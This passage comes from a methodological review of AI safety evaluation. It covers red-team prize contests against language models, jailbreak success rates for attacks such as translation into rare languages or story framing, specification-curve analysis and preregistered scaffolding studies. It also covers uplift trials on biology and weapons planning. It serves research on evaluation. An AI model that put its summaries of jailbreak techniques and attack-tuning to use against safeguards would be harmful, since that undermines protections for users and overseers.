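The auditor can't pass the system early in the same way. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance. The asymmetry makes sense because her next request might reveal a failure. A pass also applies only to that auditor's strategy, unless the strategy is certain to eventually find a failure if one exists.

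Zhou and colleagues tested auditors on a system with deliberately added faults. Auditors that followed fixed sampling plans often passed the system, while adaptive auditors found the faults much more often. This is direct evidence for the objection, although the faults were artificial and the auditors were programs.

The method's guarantee applies only to groups that make up at least a chosen share of requests (5% in the experiments), and each request must be a random draw from its group. It therefore doesn't cover some of what red teams do, such as finding a single ingenious prompt that nobody else would write, though such a prompt can prove that a weakness exists.

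Some researchers prefer Bayesian statistics, which in principle allow a team to stop testing at any time without a correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping once an estimate is precise enough for its purpose, but warns that the stopping decision may be invalid if testers choose items adaptively or the model changes during the test.

### Outside attackers and prizes

Independent attackers have less reason than a defence's developers to give up early. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours people, since a task counted as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded, but it still suggests that a test without human attackers would have missed real weaknesses.

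A prize competition can attract far more attackers than one team could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. An automated judge gave the first verdicts, and government experts could review appeals. Participants succeeded many times against every model, which shows that all 22 were vulnerable.

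The contest is less useful for ranking the models, because participants chose where to spend their effort. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated the attack success rate against it, perhaps because participants already had attacks that worked on other models. In the later Gray Swan competition, which had 464 participants, the organisers gave the models random names that differed for each participant, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). This prevented people from targeting a famous company, but they could still concentrate on whichever model seemed easiest.

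*IH-Challenge* (2026) shows how to get fairer success rates without restricting attackers' methods. In its test, 127 paid attackers each received ten assigned combinations of system and task, and could refine their attacks freely. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% after additional safety training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the outputs. They made more attempts per task against the two better-protected systems, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the lower rates. The rates still depend on the reward, which was usually a $510 bounty per combination, and attackers with much more to gain would try harder.

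A defence may survive a competition because nobody could break it, or because the best attackers found the prize too small or the rules too tedious. Brown and colleagues planned to offer separate rewards for breaking the most promising defences, so that people would try. Organisers should therefore publish how many people attacked each defence, how long they spent and what they knew, even when nobody succeeded.

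Prizes also influence what attackers look for. If organisers pay for every success, participants have a reason to repeat one easy trick. A bonus for new kinds of attack encourages a broader search. *AutoPI* recommends reporting how many kinds of technique a test covered alongside the success rate. Organisers can fix those categories and the prizes in advance, but they should leave one category open for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

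## What does it add to report every reasonable analysis instead of one?

Reporting every reasonable analysis shows how much a result depends on choices that nobody can strongly justify. Preregistration alone doesn't show this, because a team that registers a single judge won't know whether another judge would have led to the opposite conclusion.

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made, run every combination and report all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*.

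### 120 analyses of one study

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on a 2013 paper about fertility, religion and politics. That paper reported that women at the fertile stage of their menstrual cycle were less religious than other women if they were single, but more religious if they were in a relationship. The p-value for this pattern was 0.012 in a first study of 275 women and 0.004 in a second study of 502.

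Steegen et al. found five arbitrary choices behind the first result and, where they could, took the alternatives from other papers by members of the team that reported it. There were five ways to define high and low fertility, two ways to predict a woman's next period, three ways to classify her relationship, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates, which gives 180 combinations (5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2). They removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but a different figure to predict her next period.

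Of the remaining 120 analyses, 7 (6%) were significant, about what one would expect on average if there were no effect. The second study allowed a third way of predicting the next period, giving 210 consistent combinations, of which 88 (42%) were significant.

Comparing the results also shows which choices matter. In the second study, the results depended heavily on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", who might be single or in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and reduced the two sets to 40 and 70 analyses. Steegen et al. call such improvements "deflating" the multiverse. They point out that preregistration can't do this, because an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary if researchers make it in advance.

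### Testing the whole set against chance

It is hard to know what to make of 88 significant results out of 210, because all the analyses use the same data and tend to be wrong together. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, dealt with this in *Specification Curve*. Their method has three steps:

1. List the analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another.
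2. Run them all, or a random few thousand if there are too many. Plot the estimates from smallest to largest, and mark the choices behind each one underneath.
3. Shuffle the data so that any real effect disappears, run every analysis again, and repeat this several hundred times. Then compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

They tried the method on a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable analyses, in which the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Almost 99% of the estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. When they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, 425 of 500 shuffled data sets produced at least 37 significant results, so the p-value for the whole set of analyses was 0.85. The 99% agreement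 about direction was not unusual in shuffled data either (p = 0.156).

Another finding held up well. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. This result was significant in 85 of 90 analyses, and the p-value for all 90 together was below 0.002.

### Two models and twelve results

Suppose a team wants to know which of two models is safer and tests both on 200 harmful requests. It could reasonably use a trained classifier, a language model with short instructions, or a language model with a checklist as the judge. It could allow one attempt per request, or allow ten and count the request as successful if any attempt works. Each judge marks some answers as unclear, and the team could count these as harmless or harmful.

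This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, none of which is inconsistent. If the classifier never returned "unclear", its results would be the same under both treatments of that label, and the team would remove the duplicates. The table shows invented results, ordered by the gap between the models, as in a specification curve.

| Judge | Attempts | Unclear answers count as | ASR, model A | ASR, model B | A minus B (points) |
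|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10 | Harmless | 22% | 34% | −12 |
| Short instructions | 10 | Harmless | 17% | 27% | −10 |
| Checklist | 10 | Harmless | 10% | 17% | −7 |
| Classifier | 10 | Harmful | 35% | 38% | −3 |
| Checklist | 10 | Harmful | 20% | 21% | −1 |
| Checklist | 1 | Harmless | 6% | 5% | +1 |
| Short instructions | 10 | Harmful | 33% | 31% | +2 |
| Short instructions | 1 | Harmless | 11% | 8% | +3 |
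| Classifier | 1 | Harmless | 14% | 10% | +4 |
| Checklist | 1 | Harmful | 11% | 6% | +5 |
| Short instructions | 1 | Harmful | 18% | 10% | +8 |
| Classifier | 1 | Harmful | 22% | 12% | +10 |

Model A looks safer in five analyses and model B in seven. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the gaps in the top and bottom rows are each about 2.7 times their standard error. A team that reported only one analysis could therefore publish a significant result favouring either model.

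Most of the disagreement comes from the attempt limit. B looks safer in all six analyses that allow one attempt, but A looks safer in five of the six that allow ten. Model B's answers probably vary more from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts raise its failure rate more than A's. The choice of judge changes the rates a lot but hardly affects which model looks safer.

To test whether the twelve results could be due to chance, the team could toss a coin for each request and, if it lands heads, swap all of the two models' answers to that request. It would then rerun the twelve analyses and repeat this several hundred times. A low p-value would mean that the models differ in some way, but it wouldn't show which is safer, because the original analyses gave significant results in both directions.

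### Multiverses of AI experiments

Vaccaro ran a much larger set in a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested all 2,430 combinations of nine language models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the likely answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0.

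A researcher could pick three models from this set and truthfully report consistent, human-like anchoring in all three. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring. Some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others, so the wide range does not measure uncertainty about any one model.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to algorithmic fairness. They built models that used US census data to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. For each racial group, they calculated the share of insured people a model correctly identified and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labelled as insured. The unfairness score is the largest gap between groups on either measure, from 0 (no gap) to 1.

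Combining the options for nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and which algorithm to use, produced 61,440 models, whose fairness scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. The most influential decision was how to split the data between training and testing, though few developers would think of that as a fairness question.

Simson and colleagues then scored every model's fairness in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The evaluations varied in whether they compared all racial groups separately or only the majority with everyone else, whether they dropped certain groups, and which of seven populations they used, such as Los Angeles alone. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 1.0, the worst possible, under the standard method and a perfect 0 under another. They call choosing the evaluation for its result "fairness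 hacking".

The 94.5% figure probably overstates how much honest researchers would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping racial groups, and a score for Los Angeles measures something different from a national score. Some groups were so small that a few people could create a very large gap. The figure is better evidence of how easily someone could make a discriminatory model look fair.

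Safety researchers have begun to run smaller sets of analyses, like Zhang's twelve judge prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three judges. One attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its average attack success rate was 96.0% with a keyword rule, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language-model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks with two of the judges and last with the third. The team read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

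They also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna. One attack repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could collect up to five. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the change in the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

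### Separating choices from chance

The same analysis can also give different results each time it is run. Yorke (2026) measured this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of general answer quality rather than safety. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, running each set at least twice with the temperature at zero.

The overall score stayed between 49 and 54 out of 100 for all eight sets. But only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) in all 17 runs. Rerunning the standard instructions unchanged altered 21.2% of outcomes. Telling the judge to put accuracy first altered 26.9%, about three quarters of which would be expected from reruns alone.

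Without the reruns, Yorke would have blamed the instructions for all of it. The overall score barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so it may be good enough for comparing two models even when individual verdicts are unreliable. That doesn't help a team that uses a judge to flag particular answers for safety review.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

Researchers still have to choose which analyses to include, and that choice can change the conclusion. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute about teenagers' use of digital technology. One team ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that any link with well-being was small. A second team rejected some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

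Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists, but argue that rigging a whole family of analyses unnoticed is harder than picking one convenient result. A published list also lets critics see which choices they disagree about. This is a good reply to the charge that the method is subjective, but a team can still leave out a multiverse that gave unfavorable results, as Rohrer and colleagues warn.

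A related objection is that a multiverse gives equal weight to unequal analyses. In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish choices whose options are equivalent, choices whose options are not, and choices where this is uncertain. They recommend treating the uncertain cases as deliberately exploratory. In the example, one attempt and ten attempts are not equivalent because they correspond to different threat models, so the team should present two sets of six analyses, each with its own conclusion. Analyses are also unequal when some use much less of the data. Those may miss a real difference, so their failure to find one is weak evidence.

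Invalid analyses do more damage, because they can hide a real effect or make a clear answer look uncertain. Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' three judges gives the translation attack an ASR of 54% and the persuasion attack 40%. But the language-model judge, which scores whether an answer is specific and convincing, gives persuasion 53% and translation 3%. Going by the majority of judges wouldn't fix this, because the keyword rule and the classifier both rate translation higher.

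Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar case in political science, where a critic showed that much of the variation in a published multiverse came from models that didn't fit the research question. Researchers can avoid this by checking each option before including it. They should leave out, for example, a judge that often misclassifies a translated request as harmful help.

### Does the cost multiply?

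The number of analyses often grows faster than the work needed to run them. In the twelve-result example, the team needs 4,000 answers (200 requests, two models and ten attempts), and the one-attempt analyses can reuse the first of each ten. Three judges give 12,000 verdicts. A single analysis with ten attempts would need the same 4,000 answers but only 4,000 verdicts, so the multiverse triples the judging and requires no extra attacks. Choices that affect the answers add more work. Adding a second temperature, for example, would double the number of answers.

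When there are too many reasonable analyses to run, researchers can run a random sample. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their 61,440 models was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, though not to rank the minor ones.

AI agents can also make it easy to produce many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs ran 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and welfare. But someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable.

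### The median, the range or the worst result

The choice of summary can decide which model looks safer. Over all twelve results in the example, the median ASR is 17.5% for model A and 14.5% for model B, which favours B. The highest is 35% for A and 38% for B, which favours A. The averages are identical, at 18.25%.

Reporting the median suggests that results near the middle are the most likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues call this an "illusion of probability", because the number of analyses that give a result depends on which options the researchers listed. They discuss a stricter view, in which any result from a justified analysis is a possible answer, however rare it is in the set. On that view, it is better to report the range.

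For a safety decision, it matters who would make each choice in real life. Attackers choose their own settings and will look for ones that work. In Maple and colleagues' test of the code attack, the best of 36 settings reached an ASR of 81%, but the median works out to only 2%. The median would be badly misleading here, so a decision should rest on the highest ASR an attacker could reach within their budget. Because the highest of many results is partly luck, the team should measure that setting again on new requests.

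Attackers don't choose the judge, so the highest attack success rate (ASR) across several judges may just come from the one with the most false alarms. A judge that called every answer harmful would give every model an ASR of 100%. The team should first use human labels to exclude or correct poor judges, then report the range that remains.

Suppose a company will release a model only if its ASR after ten attempts is below 25%. If every remaining analysis falls on the same side of that limit, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In the example, model A passes in four of the six analyses and model B in two. The company would need more human labels and a rule for unclear answers before it could say that either model had passed.

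### Registering the whole set

Researchers can preregister a multiverse as easily as a single analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues suggested this in 2015, because someone who registers one of several valid analyses may unknowingly commit to a conclusion. Vaccaro recommends listing every model, prompt and setting in advance, and the rule for combining the results, then reporting all of them. Gringras (2026) planned a main curve of 18 analyses and an exploratory one of 384 for the preregistered study *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

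A plan for the example would need to cover:

- the options for each choice, with a reason for including each one
- the combinations to leave out
- the choices that define separate questions, such as the attempt limit
- the number of unchanged reruns, as Yorke recommends
- the treatment of runs that fail
- the summary and the rule for reaching a conclusion

Failed runs are easy to leave out of a paper. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a multiverse analysis with preregistered decisions. In that analysis, one language model failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable training settings, a problem that published studies rarely mention. If researchers state in their plan how many results to expect, readers can notice when some are missing.

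The rule for reaching a conclusion matters most, since a team that had seen the table could choose the median to favour B or the highest rate to favour A. A team might instead commit in advance to calling a model safer at a given attempt limit only if that model has the lower ASR in all six analyses and the shuffling test gives a p-value below 0.05. At ten attempts, neither model would qualify, because one of the six analyses favours B. At one attempt, B has the lower rate in all six, but only two of the gaps are more than twice their standard error. The conclusion would then depend on the shuffling test result, since near-unanimous agreement about direction can easily be chance, as the hurricane study illustrates.

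## What happened when safety studies were preregistered?

Too few AI safety studies have been preregistered to compare them with unregistered ones, as Scheel and colleagues did in psychology, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The fullest is Gringras's study of how safety scores change when a model works inside a larger program. Registration made the study's failed predictions visible and gave readers a plan to check the analysis against. It did not ensure that the test questions measured what they were meant to, and the first published list of departures from the plan contained errors.

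### Six models, run four ways

Most safety benchmarks send each question straight to the model, but in products the model often runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, splits up its work or makes it review its own answers. Gringras tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Before collecting data, he posted his hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model to a public registry.

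Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, answered the same questions in four ways:

- directly, with no scaffold
- with ReAct, which lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer and can prompt a revision
- with map-reduce, which splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results

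The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third tests for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user thinks. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look alarming. The first three are multiple-choice and have an answer key. A language-model judge graded the fourth after a program removed signs of which scaffold produced each answer. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses.

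Without a scaffold, 75.9% of responses were safe. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe response for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points.

With this many responses, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the plan also set an equivalence margin of two points either way. Gringras considered this the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a model. A scaffold counts as equivalent to no scaffold if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies within the margin. Both of the 0.8-point differences were statistically significant, but the intervals were −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic, so both scaffolds met this criterion.

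The margin gave a more stable result than the significance test. The critic's effect was not significant in the first version of the paper, from March 2026 (p = 0.066), but it was in the October version, after further exclusions and corrections (p = 0.017). Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 makes it non-significant again. The critic was within the margin in both versions. If the plan had relied on significance alone, the conclusion about the critic would have changed between versions, although the estimated effect changed by only about 0.2 points.

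However, the equivalence holds only for the average over four quite different benchmarks. The table shows the change in the percentage of safe responses on each.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
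| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic made models much worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA, and the two effects largely cancelled out in its overall result. That result would badly mislead a company worried about social bias. Only four of the twelve scaffold-benchmark combinations were equivalent to no scaffold: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the critic on the last. Gringras reports these figures and treats the benchmark-level results as primary, but a reader who saw only that two scaffolds stayed within a preregistered margin would not learn how much the effects differed between benchmarks.

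Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Under map-reduce, the share of responses that resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

### A failed prediction and its explanation

Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA, because factual questions involve no conflict between being helpful and being safe. Instead, map-reduce caused a drop on TruthfulQA that was the largest in the study. Only one of his four registered predictions about particular benchmarks, that the critic would reduce sycophancy, came true. Without a public plan, he could easily have written the paper as though he had expected the TruthfulQA result.

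The surprise led Gringras to examine how map-reduce split up the questions, and he found that it usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained something that looked like answer options, but only 8 of the 423 smaller questions did. He then put the options back for 200 questions and tested five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of the questions safely without a scaffold and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. Three other models regained between 40% and 66% of their losses, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

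This raised the broader question of how much safety scores depend on the multiple-choice format. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. These gaps are several times larger than the overall effects of ReAct and the critic. In the open-ended form, Claude Opus 4.6 also replaced GPT-5.2 as the model that looked least sycophantic.

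These differences reflect the grading method as well as the format, since an answer key graded one form and a language-model judge graded the other. The TruthfulQA figure also rests on only 30 questions. None of the hypotheses registered for the main study concerned format, so the finding is exploratory. It is probably the most useful finding in the paper, but another team would need to test it on new questions with its own preregistered plan.

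The March version also estimated that format accounted for 40% to 89% of the map-reduce drop and that the rest was a real loss of safety. Gringras withdrew that split in October because restoring the options also changes the prompts in other ways.

### 18 analyses and 384 more

The study also includes two specification curves. The main one combines three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, giving 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, with the odds of a safe response between 27% and 49% lower than without a scaffold.

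The exploratory curve varies nine choices across 384 analyses. Map-reduce appears in 256 of these, and 233 (91%) show a significant loss of safety. The critic's results are much less consistent. It slightly lowers safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of its exploratory analyses show a significant improvement, so a paper with a single analysis could have reported either a loss or an improvement.

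The plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses and for 500 shuffles of the data, which would have tested the curve as a whole. Gringras ran fewer analyses and notes that counting significant results does not test the whole curve. These departures hardly matter for map-reduce but matter more for the small effects, because the plan listed 29 choices that could be varied, and he varied three in one curve and nine in the other.

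The choice of scorer could have done more damage. The plan specified a language-model judge for the refusal benchmark, but an early version of the paper used keyword rules instead. The two scorers agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Gringras later returned to the registered judge and compared the results. The keyword rules would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, 39.3% of map-reduce's intermediate steps seemed to leak information that the model should have withheld when scored by keywords, compared with 4.4% when scored by the judge. The plan was useful here because it fixed the scorer before anyone knew which findings depended on it.

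Neither the plan nor the specification curves would have revealed a programming error in a side experiment with commercial scaffolds. The scoring program searched each response for a single capital letter, and read the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds. Gringras found the error by reading the responses, and the gap shrank to 15 points once he fixed it.

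### Where the study left its plan

The first sycophancy questions came from a collection about a model's awareness of itself and did not measure sycophancy. The collection includes questions such as whether the model has a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models), which a model can get wrong without being sycophantic. Gringras replaced the first questions with ones in which a user expresses a strong opinion and the model can agree or disagree. He now uses questions about AI facts as a control unrelated to safety.

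If he had followed the plan exactly, he would have precisely measured the wrong thing. But replacing a benchmark after data collection has begun is also an easy way to discard an unwelcome result. In this case, readers can compare the two sets of questions and judge the change without knowing any results.

How much the other changes matter depends on the size of the effect they might have influenced. Gringras records changes in a numbered log, with each registered choice beside what he did, and describes some others in the text. The main changes follow.

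| Plan | What happened | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline for each question | The software could not fit it, so he used a simpler regression that allows for repeated use of the same questions | Very unlikely to explain a 7.3-point drop, but could make a 0.8-point effect significant or not |
| Five models | He added Mistral Large 2 | Little, since the March version reports the same conclusions without it |
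| Scaffolded answers of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) | A configuration error set the limit at 1,024 | Could have cut off long answers and made scaffolds look worse |
| 1,000 to 2,000 analyses and 500 shuffles | 18 main and 384 exploratory analyses | Little for map-reduce, more for the small effects |
| New questions for a follow-up experiment | All 600 questions came from the main study | The follow-up cannot independently confirm the main results |

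The follow-up, which was registered separately, tested whether the wording of the instructions inside a scaffold affects safety scores when the number of steps stays the same. Telling models to check aggressively for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22 points, often because they answered "unknown" when the text contained the answer. Such a consistent effect is unlikely to be chance. But the questions overlapped with those in the main study, contrary to the plan, and Gringras did not run the registered tests or apply the registered exclusions. He rightly calls the results descriptive rather than confirmatory.

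A log is useful only if it is accurate, and the October version contradicts three of the departures listed in the March log. According to the March log, ReAct had no tools, the critic allowed two rounds of revision, and the benchmark's instructions were in the user's message. According to the October version, all three followed the plan, with three tools, one revision and the instructions in the system prompt. The October version seems right about the tools, because 3,517 of the saved ReAct responses used one. Gringras also wrote in March that changing the statistical model had not affected the estimates, but in October he wrote that he had no fitted version of the registered model to compare.

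He also discovered that the 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. After he removed these and other invalid responses, Gemini 3 Pro's overall safety rate without a scaffold rose from 69.5% to 89.6%, which moved it from fifth of the six models to first. Most of that rise came from leaving the sycophancy benchmark out of its average. Every model scores badly on that benchmark, and the other models' averages still included it, so the new ranking does not show that Gemini 3 Pro is the safest model.

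Gringras published these corrections himself, and the code is public. But anyone who relied on the March log would have misunderstood how he ran the experiment.

### Attempts elsewhere in computing

Machine learning researchers had tried preregistration before, though not specifically for safety. At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, reviewers assessed proposals before the experiments were run, much as journals do with registered reports.

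Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for predictive modeling*, proposed a short template for preregistering studies that measure how well a model predicts. They were concerned that researchers make choices after seeing results and sometimes accidentally reuse test data, even though researchers in this area already hold back test data, which many would say makes a plan unnecessary. A plan can specify when the team will open the test set and which measure it will report.

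Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool* that some software engineering venues also accept registered reports. Their own study combined a plan with held-out data. They asked language models to check code for security flaws and gave them notes from an automated code analyser. Some notes gave false assurances, claiming that the code contained a safety check it lacked. Others gave false alarms, claiming that an existing check was missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

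Liu and Gao divided 916 pairs of flawed and repaired code into four non-overlapping sets, developed their ideas on some and tested them on others. They tried several ways to make models more sceptical of the notes. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, gained 18 points on the set they were studying but failed to replicate on held-out code. Like the luckiest of the twelve attack settings, it was the best of several attempts, and without the held-out data Liu and Gao would probably have recommended it. Another method, which checks each note in a separate step, gained 12 points in a test planned in advance on 300 unseen pairs (p = 0.002). With a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

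They also registered the hypothesis that false assurances sway models more than false alarms do, before testing seven new models and confirming it. They call this registration internal and have released it with their data. It is better than an unrecorded plan, but a public registration would give outsiders stronger evidence that the hypothesis came before the results.

### Trials with human participants

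The methods of clinical trials apply most directly to studies of "uplift", meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how well they do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls preregistration essential for these trials, because the results can influence whether a company releases a model. It suggests that government AI safety institutes host registries with restricted access, since a detailed plan might help someone do harm.

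They also found few such trials, and many had small samples or no control group. One of the better-known early studies, by the RAND Corporation, compared biological attack plans from only 15 teams.

The largest public trial of laboratory work is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It used harmless materials to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off, and the rest had only the internet.

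The registered main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference far from significant (p = 0.759). On the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, but Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into these steps only after finding that few people had finished.

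This team changed its plan too. It registered the detailed statistical analysis only after the trial had started. It lowered the success threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original threshold. It also replaced the registered statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare.

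The last change affected one verdict. For growing cells, the counts were 53 of 77 with AI and 42 of 76 without it. The originally registered test, which had no correction for small samples, would have given a p-value of about 0.04 instead of 0.059, and the team could have reported a significant benefit from AI.

Readers still have good reason to trust the choice, because the team made it blind. Participants submitted their samples under code names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment mixed the groups' samples together. The people who revised the threshold and the test could see that few participants were succeeding, but not which group each participant was in. Blinding therefore let them respond to the data without being influenced by the difference they were trying to measure, which an unblinded team could not have ensured.

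The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

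Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest worrying effect in advance, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of finding it. The trial rules out a fivefold increase for these tasks and models, but not a doubling. The registration set no limit for declaring AI safe, so readers have to decide for themselves how large an increase would be worrying.

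Results can also vary greatly with the task. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Unlike lab work, these problems do not require steady hands or the ability to recognise unhealthy cells. A registered plan can stop a team from switching between these outcomes after seeing the results, but someone still has to decide which outcome better indicates the danger.

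*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The team specified in advance who counted as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover and what would count as a material increase in ability. It also distinguished between using AI to write a new plan and using it to improve an existing one. Some AI-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material increase only for radiological weapons.

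## Can a plan bind researchers who can rerun the experiment for a dollar?

A plan can bind honest researchers, but it can't stop others from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. Some arrangements make this kind of cheating much harder, such as registering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Clinical trial investigators are supposed to register a trial before they recruit patients, when nobody can know the results. Anyone can query an AI model from the day of its release, and the results may arrive within minutes. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the team ran two pilot experiments and wrote its verdicts on both in about 15 minutes. The team says it had filed its plans earlier, but when a plan and results are from the same day, a reader usually can't tell which came first.

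Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, named this abuse PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known". It happens in medicine too. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, cite a check of 323 clinical trials, 45 (14%) of which were registered only after the study was complete.

Yamada expected rich laboratories to find it easiest to repeat an experiment until it works, because each repeat costs money. With AI models, that obstacle has nearly disappeared. Suppose a researcher tries 100 attack settings, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, on the same 100 prompts. At a dollar and 30 seconds per setting, this costs $100 and takes 50 minutes, and her best setting will show an ASR of between 62% and 63% on average.

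She could then register that setting and rerun it on the same 100 prompts. If her luck came from randomness in the model's answers, the second result will fall back towards 50%. But if the setting happened to suit those prompts, and the model answers consistently, she will get about 62% again and can present it as a confirmed prediction.

### The objection and the reply

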